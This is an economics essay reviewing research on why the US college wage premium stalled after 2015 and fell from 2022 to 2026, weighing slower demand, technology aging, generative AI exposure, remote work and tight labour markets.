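Rising returns to schooling explain only 33 per cent of the growth in US wage inequality between 2000 and 2023, compared with 75 per cent in the previous two decades, according to Katz. In his data, the college wage premium kept rising until 2015 and has been flat since. The growing gap among graduates, including the rise of the top 1 per cent, accounts for the other large part of the increase in inequality since 1980.

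The race model predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than graduates received. The model already accounts for the number of graduates, so the error must come from demand, the elasticity of substitution (σ), or something the model leaves out. The premium also appears to have fallen sharply after 2022 in more recent wage data, which is a second puzzle.

### Slower growth in demand

In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) looked for the cause of the premium's plateau in data for 1961 to 2023. They compared the weekly pay of full-time workers whose highest qualification is a college degree with that of those whose highest is a high school diploma. McKay (2025) explains in *What happened to the college wage premium* that this gap grew from 39 per cent in 1980 to 79 per cent in 2000 and then stagnated.

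Bengali and her colleagues extend Card and Lemieux's model, which has a separate premium for each age group, by also separating men from women, which gives 16 groups. Women were under 40 per cent of the college-educated workforce in the early 1960s and about half in recent years. By 2023 women supplied almost 50 per cent more college labour than high school labour, so a model of men alone would miss much of the growth in supply.

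The simplest version of their equation gives very different results before and after 1996. The last row of the table is the time trend multiplied by σ.

| | 1961–1996 | 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the premium of 10 log points more relative supply | −4.0 log points | −1.7 log points |
| Implied σ | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Time trend in the premium, per year | +2.0 log points | +0.5 log points |
| Implied growth in relative demand, per year | 5.0% | 3.0% |

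The time trend fell by three quarters, but implied demand growth fell by only about two fifths. The rest of the decline in the trend comes from the higher σ, which weakens the effect of demand on relative pay. Applying the earlier equation to the later years would overestimate the 2023 premium by about 25 log points.

The later estimate of σ is very imprecise. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 3 to 38, compared with 2.2 to 3.0 for the earlier period. The data therefore suggest that σ rose, but not by how much.

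In their preferred version, Bengali and her colleagues let both the trend and σ change gradually. They conclude that demand raised the premium until about 2010 and has lowered it since. Online job postings offer some independent support, because the number specifying a college degree has fallen since 2010 relative to the number specifying a high school diploma.

The preferred version fits the whole period well, partly because its several curves can bend to match the data. It also implies, oddly, that the growing supply of graduates starts to raise the premium after about 2005. Bengali and colleagues are reluctant to rely much on this result. Their study is good evidence that demand slowed, but it doesn't explain why.

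### Why demand might have slowed

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand, whose work Frey and Osborne cited in 2013, offered one explanation in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016). Companies needed many skilled workers to install information technology and reorganise around it, but fewer people to run the systems once they were in place. Demand for skill therefore peaked in about 2000, and graduates began to take less-skilled jobs, pushing less-educated workers into worse jobs or out of work.

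On this account, the college wage premium is a poor guide to how graduates are doing. If graduates' pay falls by 5 per cent and their competition for other jobs lowers high school workers' pay by 5 per cent too, the premium doesn't change.

Real earnings only partly fit this. In Bengali and colleagues' data, college graduates' real pay began to fall around 2000 but rose again during the recovery from the 2007–2009 recession. Pay for high school graduates changed little overall, trending down for men and up for women.

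Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, emphasise the age of technologies. Graduates learn to use a new technology faster than other workers. As the technology ages, it becomes standardised and easier to use, and graduates lose their advantage. The premium is therefore high when many of the technologies in use are young.

NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. When a technology first appears, 57 per cent of the jobs associated with it require a degree. That share falls to 34 per cent after 80 years.

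Suppose half of an economy's jobs involve brand-new technologies and the other half involve 80-year-old ones. Employers then require a degree for 45.5 per cent of jobs. If a burst of invention raises the new technologies' share to 70 per cent, employers require a degree for about 50 per cent of jobs. When invention slows, the technologies age and this percentage gradually falls, even if each new technology favours graduates as much as earlier ones did.

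The number of new technologies in the United States was 25 to 30 a year before 1970, reached nearly 250 in the late 1980s, and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. With these figures, the model produces a 32 per cent rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, and a flattening afterwards.

This explanation is more convincing than a change in a trend line's slope, because the slowdown is measured from patents and job postings rather than from the wages it is meant to explain. Unlike a national trend, the model can also be tested against differences between places. New technologies spread from dense cities to other places, so the premium should have risen more in cities. Between 1980 and 2005 the gap between urban and rural premiums grew by 8.7 log points, and the model accounts for 6.2 of them. However, the results depend on how well text searches can identify and date a "new technology".

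In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found a similar life cycle in occupations, using job titles that appeared for the first time in the Census Bureau's list of occupations. New titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than older work, after allowing for workers' characteristics, occupation, industry and county. Titles from the 1970s paid slightly less than older work. The premium was several times larger for new work linked to a technology, which supports the idea that people earn more while their expertise is still scarce.

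New work by itself explains very little of the college premium. Workers with advanced degrees were only 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to do such work. Even if all of it paid 9 log points more, roughly the figure for the newest technology-linked titles, it would add about a quarter of a log point to the pay gap. This calculation leaves out any effect on pay differences between whole occupations and industries, which could be much larger, so the study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large it is.

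Both 2026 papers imply that a wave of new technology should raise the premium at first, because graduates learn to use it sooner. A fall in the premium just as generative AI was spreading therefore needs further explanation. Older technologies may still be becoming standard faster than AI creates new specialist work, or AI may be unusually easy to use from the start.

### The fall from 2022 to 2026

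In a 2026 working paper, José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín report that US graduates earned 87 per cent more than other workers in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026, a fall in the premium from 0.626 to 0.575 in log terms. Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation scores had pointed towards a rise. The paper's abstract appears in a Marginal Revolution blog post named after it, *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*.

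This measure differs from those used by Katz and by Bengali and her colleagues. According to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026), it compares the hourly pay of everyone who has at least a bachelor's degree with that of everyone who doesn't, including high school dropouts and people with some college. By this measure, the premium peaked in the mid-2010s and has returned to its mid-1990s level.

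The recent fall in the premium may depend on the data used. Bengali and her colleagues found that the gap in weekly pay widened slightly between the pandemic and 2023. They point out that David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, using hourly pay, found faster wage gains for less-educated workers in the same period. Bengali and her colleagues' data cover only the first year of the fall that Azar and his colleagues report, so these two studies don't directly contradict each other, but nobody has yet shown the same fall in the weekly series.

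Azar and his colleagues also used the race model to infer demand and concluded that relative demand for graduates fell in every year from 2022 to 2026. The wage equation can be used to check how much this conclusion depends on σ. If σ is 1.62, the premium's 5.1-log-point fall over the four years means that relative demand fell if relative supply grew by less than about 8.3 log points (1.62 × 5.1).

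The table gives this break-even point for several values of σ. It also shows the change in demand if supply grew at 1.65 per cent a year, Goldin and Katz's estimate for 1990–2005, or at 2.13 per cent a year, the average in Autor, Goldin and Katz's data for 1979–2017.

| σ | Supply growth at which demand is unchanged | Change in demand if supply grew 1.65% a year | Change in demand if supply grew 2.13% a year |
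|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 8.3 log points | −1.7 log points | +0.3 log points |
| 2.5 | 12.8 | −6.2 | −4.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | −13.8 | −11.9 |
| 6 | 30.6 | −24.0 | −22.1 |

If σ is 1.62, demand fell slightly or did not change, depending on supply, but it clearly fell at any of the higher values. The calculation is approximate because the 1.62 estimate is based on weekly pay and a comparison with high school graduates only.

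The abstract describes this as the first sustained fall in relative demand in a series that goes back to 1914. But the long series that Autor, Goldin and Katz built has only four data points before 1963, so a four-year fall in, say, the 1920s would not show. Goldin and Katz's estimates also show demand falling in the 1940s, probably because of unions and wartime pressure on wages. The recent fall may likewise have causes other than technology.

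### How much of the fall AI explains

Azar and his colleagues estimate that AI exposure accounts for roughly 28 per cent of the fall. They used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and compared wage growth in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The calculation has three steps:

1. By 2026, wages in a fully exposed occupation were 0.086 lower, in logs, than they would have been if they had grown as fast as wages in an unexposed one.
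2. In 2022, the average exposure of graduates' occupations was 0.473 and that of other workers' occupations was 0.302, a difference of 0.171.
3. Multiplying 0.086 by 0.171 gives 0.0147, or about 1.5 of the 5.1 log points by which the premium fell.

Azar and his colleagues call these patterns "noncausal". The first step is to treat slower wage growth in exposed occupations as an effect of AI, although anything else that held back office work after 2022 would also have slowed it. The person who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution didn't think AI was driving the change, but gave no reasons.

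The calculation also assumes that AI affected graduates and other workers in the same occupation equally. If AI lowered graduates' pay more than other workers' pay, it would account for more than 28 per cent of the fall. If graduates who left exposed occupations competed for work elsewhere and lowered pay there, the comparison would understate how much AI reduced wages in general, but the effect on the premium would be less clear.

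In a companion paper, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th in industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, median hourly wages in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to the less exposed ones in the same industry. They found no detectable change in employment.

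Pay for new jobs fell further. In data from Revelio, which collects online career profiles and job advertisements, advertised wages had fallen by 8.7 per cent and starting wages by 10.8 per cent in relative terms by 2026. This makes sense, since employers can offer a new recruit less without cutting anyone's salary. The figure for advertised wages is more reliable because Revelio estimates many starting wages from details such as job title and location.

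If employers simply wanted fewer workers, employment would usually fall along with pay. Azar and colleagues suggest that people in exposed occupations have fewer alternative jobs. The share who moved directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Workers also became less likely to leave over low pay. If workers have nowhere better to go, an employer can hold down wages and still keep its staff. Some of AI's effect on pay may therefore come from weakening workers' bargaining power, before machines have taken over many tasks.

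### Schooling and experience within occupations

The 28 per cent estimate concerns differences between occupations, whereas *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) examines how much an extra year of schooling or experience was worth within them. It compares the most exposed quarter of US occupations with the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release, using an exposure index that predates the release.

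Before the release, each additional year of schooling raised pay in the exposed occupations by 7.5 log points. Afterward, this return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the change in the least exposed occupations, or about 2.2 log points for four years of college.

Their explanation divides what a worker knows into two parts. Schooling mostly provides codified knowledge, which people can write down and AI can now supply. Experience provides judgement that workers acquire through practice. In the model, a worker's codified knowledge, E, and the machine's, M, are perfect substitutes, so only their sum counts. In one version, the return to schooling is

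return = λ × θ × E/(E + M)

where λ is the rate at which schooling adds to codified knowledge and θ is the share of output that depends on such knowledge. If θ stays the same, the return falls in proportion to the worker's share of the codified knowledge, E/(E + M). A fall from 7.5 to 6.95 requires that share to drop from 1 to about 0.93. Machines would need to supply only about 8 per cent as much codified knowledge as the worker already has.

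In this model, the return to schooling falls even if AI makes graduates more productive. Graduates may earn more than before, but workers without degrees gain more because AI supplies knowledge they lacked.

The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 log points for those 25 years in. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that practical judgement becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easy to obtain, and that people learn it fastest early in their careers. Older workers also have experience with methods that AI has made obsolete.

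These figures measure the value of one more year of experience, not total pay, so they don't show that young workers gained and older workers lost. Added up year by year, the changes show that newcomers did worst. Someone with 18 years' experience gained about 2.8 log points relative to a newcomer, and someone with 25 years' gained about 2.4. Azar and his colleagues find a similar pattern by seniority in their companion paper. By 2026, wages in highly exposed junior positions had fallen by about 7.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones, compared with 3.2 per cent in mid-level positions and no clear change in senior ones. Even workers over 40 lost pay if they were in junior positions.

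Levy Yeyati and his colleagues found no effect when they moved the assumed date of the change to the start of the pandemic, and leaving out the technology sector made little difference. A change in how the Census Bureau records very high earnings could have distorted the results, but applying one rule to all years gave a fall of 0.53 log points instead of 0.55. These checks do not rule out something else that began in late 2022 and affected educated office workers in particular. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that AI has contributed to the fall, because the theory predicts separate changes for schooling and experience, and both appear in the data.

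### Young workers and new graduates

Employers can also respond to AI by hiring fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

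More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The losses were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist with tasks.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not present this as a causal estimate. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The gap also shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or it could be a result of AI itself, since AI does the kind of work that graduates do.

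The payroll study found that companies were adjusting employment rather than basic pay, whereas Azar and his colleagues found lower pay and no change in total employment. The employment results are compatible because a fall among the youngest workers may not show up in total employment. The pay results are harder to reconcile. Payroll records mostly cover people who already have jobs, so they might miss lower offers to new recruits, but Azar and his colleagues also found a decline in median wages for all workers in an occupation.

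Lower hiring may even inflate the measured premium. Young graduates earn less than older ones, so the average pay of employed graduates rises when fewer young graduates find work. Economists can correct for this by holding the age mix fixed, as Katz and Murphy did, but people who never get a graduate job still don't appear in graduates' wages.

In *Graduating Into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau study, Tucker, Warren and Cody Orr followed people by college subject instead of occupation. They calculated each subject's AI exposure from the jobs its graduates used to take, so the measure doesn't depend on where graduates ended up after AI arrived. The September 2026 version estimates that, for the most exposed new graduates, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent. Part of the loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, the downward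 movement that Beaudry, Green and Sand described.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), however, found that recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed, and losses in a few subjects may be too small to affect the average for all graduates.

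Several 2025 studies, listed in the slides for Katz's talk that year, also had mixed results. Humlum and Vestergaard found that language models had so far had little effect on wages or hours in Denmark. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no effect on US employment or unemployment, while Johnston and Makridis found small gains in sectors where AI assists workers and losses where it replaces them. The null results are weaker evidence about 2026, because the effects seem to have grown. The gap in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data rose from 15 per cent in June 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, by the same simple measure.

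### Other causes of the fall

Even if the estimate for AI is right, more than 70 per cent of the fall since 2022 needs another explanation. Katz's slides list remote work, tight labour markets, inflation and AI as possible reasons why the race model has failed since the pandemic.

When labour markets are tight, employers have to compete for low-paid staff, which raises pay at the bottom and narrows the pay gap. According to The College Investor, real hourly pay for workers without degrees rose by about 3.3 per cent between 2022 and 2026, while graduates' real pay fell by about 2 per cent. In log points, the gains for workers without degrees account for about three fifths of the narrowing, and competition for low-paid staff could explain that part. It can't easily explain why graduates' real pay fell, which had not happened over a comparable period since at least the 1980s.

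Inflation may have lowered graduates' real pay early in the period, because prices can rise faster than salaries that employers review only once a year. This effect should have weakened with each round of pay rises, so it is a poor explanation for a gap that was still narrowing in 2026.

Remote work may have lowered the college wage premium. About 40 per cent of college-educated workers work remotely, compared with under 10 per cent of high school-educated workers, and people who value working from home may accept lower pay for it. If they accept 5 per cent less, an illustrative figure, the 30-point difference in remote work would lower the premium by about 1.5 log points, as much as the estimated effect of AI. These graduates would earn less but would not necessarily be worse off. Because remote work expanded in 2020, this explanation requires pay to have adjusted slowly.

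The effects of remote work could also be mistaken for those of AI, because many jobs that people can do from home are highly exposed to AI. Azar and his colleagues accounted for remote work in their companion paper and still found lower wages in exposed occupations, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work.

Technology companies hired heavily after the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks the Census Bureau's results strengthen the case that AI matters, but still treats these cutbacks as part of the explanation. They would have affected many young graduates in occupations exposed to AI at about the time ChatGPT was released.

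The boom probably contributed to the first part of the fall, but it doesn't explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the same gap among young workers when they left out technology companies and computer occupations. By November 2022, employment in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the later losses took it below that level. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

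Timing is the strongest argument against blaming AI too much for the decline in the college wage premium. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the trouble in these jobs to before ChatGPT's release, the usual starting point. The premium stopped rising in about 2015, and Bengali and her colleagues think demand had been pushing it down since about 2010. AI could therefore have sped up the decline but not started it.

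### Whether education has won

The fall in the premium is probably too large to be explained by education overtaking technology, although the supply of graduates did keep growing after 2022. With σ at 1.62, relative demand for graduates grew by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1979 and 2017. If demand had kept growing at that rate, relative supply would have had to grow by 21.5 log points in four years to produce the observed fall, or 5.4 per cent a year, which is faster even than in the 1970s. In a workforce where 40 per cent of people have degrees, the share would have to reach 45 per cent within four years.

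The supply of college-educated workers would have had to grow even faster if σ, the elasticity of substitution between college and non-college workers, is higher. Growth in demand for college-educated workers must therefore have slowed a great deal, whether or not demand fell, and this slowdown is the main reason education has caught up with technology.

A larger supply of graduates and a shift in demand away from them can each lower graduates' real pay and raise everyone else's, so real pay alone can't show which of the two is the cause. The table assumes that graduates receive 60 per cent of all pay and that the premium falls by 5.1 log points. "Average pay" is the average change in pay across the two groups, weighted by each group's share of all pay.

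| Cause of the fall | Average pay | Graduates' pay | Other workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More graduates, same technology | 0 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Weaker relative demand, no gain in average pay | 0 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Weaker relative demand, large productivity gain | +4 | +2.0 | +7.1 |
| Weaker relative demand, workers lose out to machines | −3 | −5.0 | +0.1 |

The actual changes were a fall of about 2 log points for graduates and a rise of about 3.2 for others, very close to the first two rows. Average pay, measured this way, hardly moved, because the gains of workers without degrees roughly offset graduates' losses. These figures do not yet show a large productivity gain that workers have shared.

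The first two rows differ in who has a degree. Existing graduates lose the same small amount whether the premium falls because more people graduate or because demand has weakened. But when more people graduate, the additional graduates move from the lower wage to the higher one, a gain that nobody gets when demand weakens.

If demand continues to weaken, graduates' real pay will depend on how much AI raises output. In the third row, the premium falls but graduates still earn more than before, because AI raises productivity enough to benefit both groups. In the last row, most of the gain goes to the owners of the machines, which is the expected result of "so-so" automation of graduate work.

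In 2026 graduates still earned about 78 per cent more per hour than workers without a degree, although part of that gap reflects differences between people who go to college and people who don't. The premium is smaller than it was in 2022, which makes college a worse investment, particularly for someone who has to borrow, but it doesn't mean that a prospective student would earn more without a degree. Pay and hiring have weakened most in junior positions, which is a more immediate concern for new students because those are the jobs they will be looking for.
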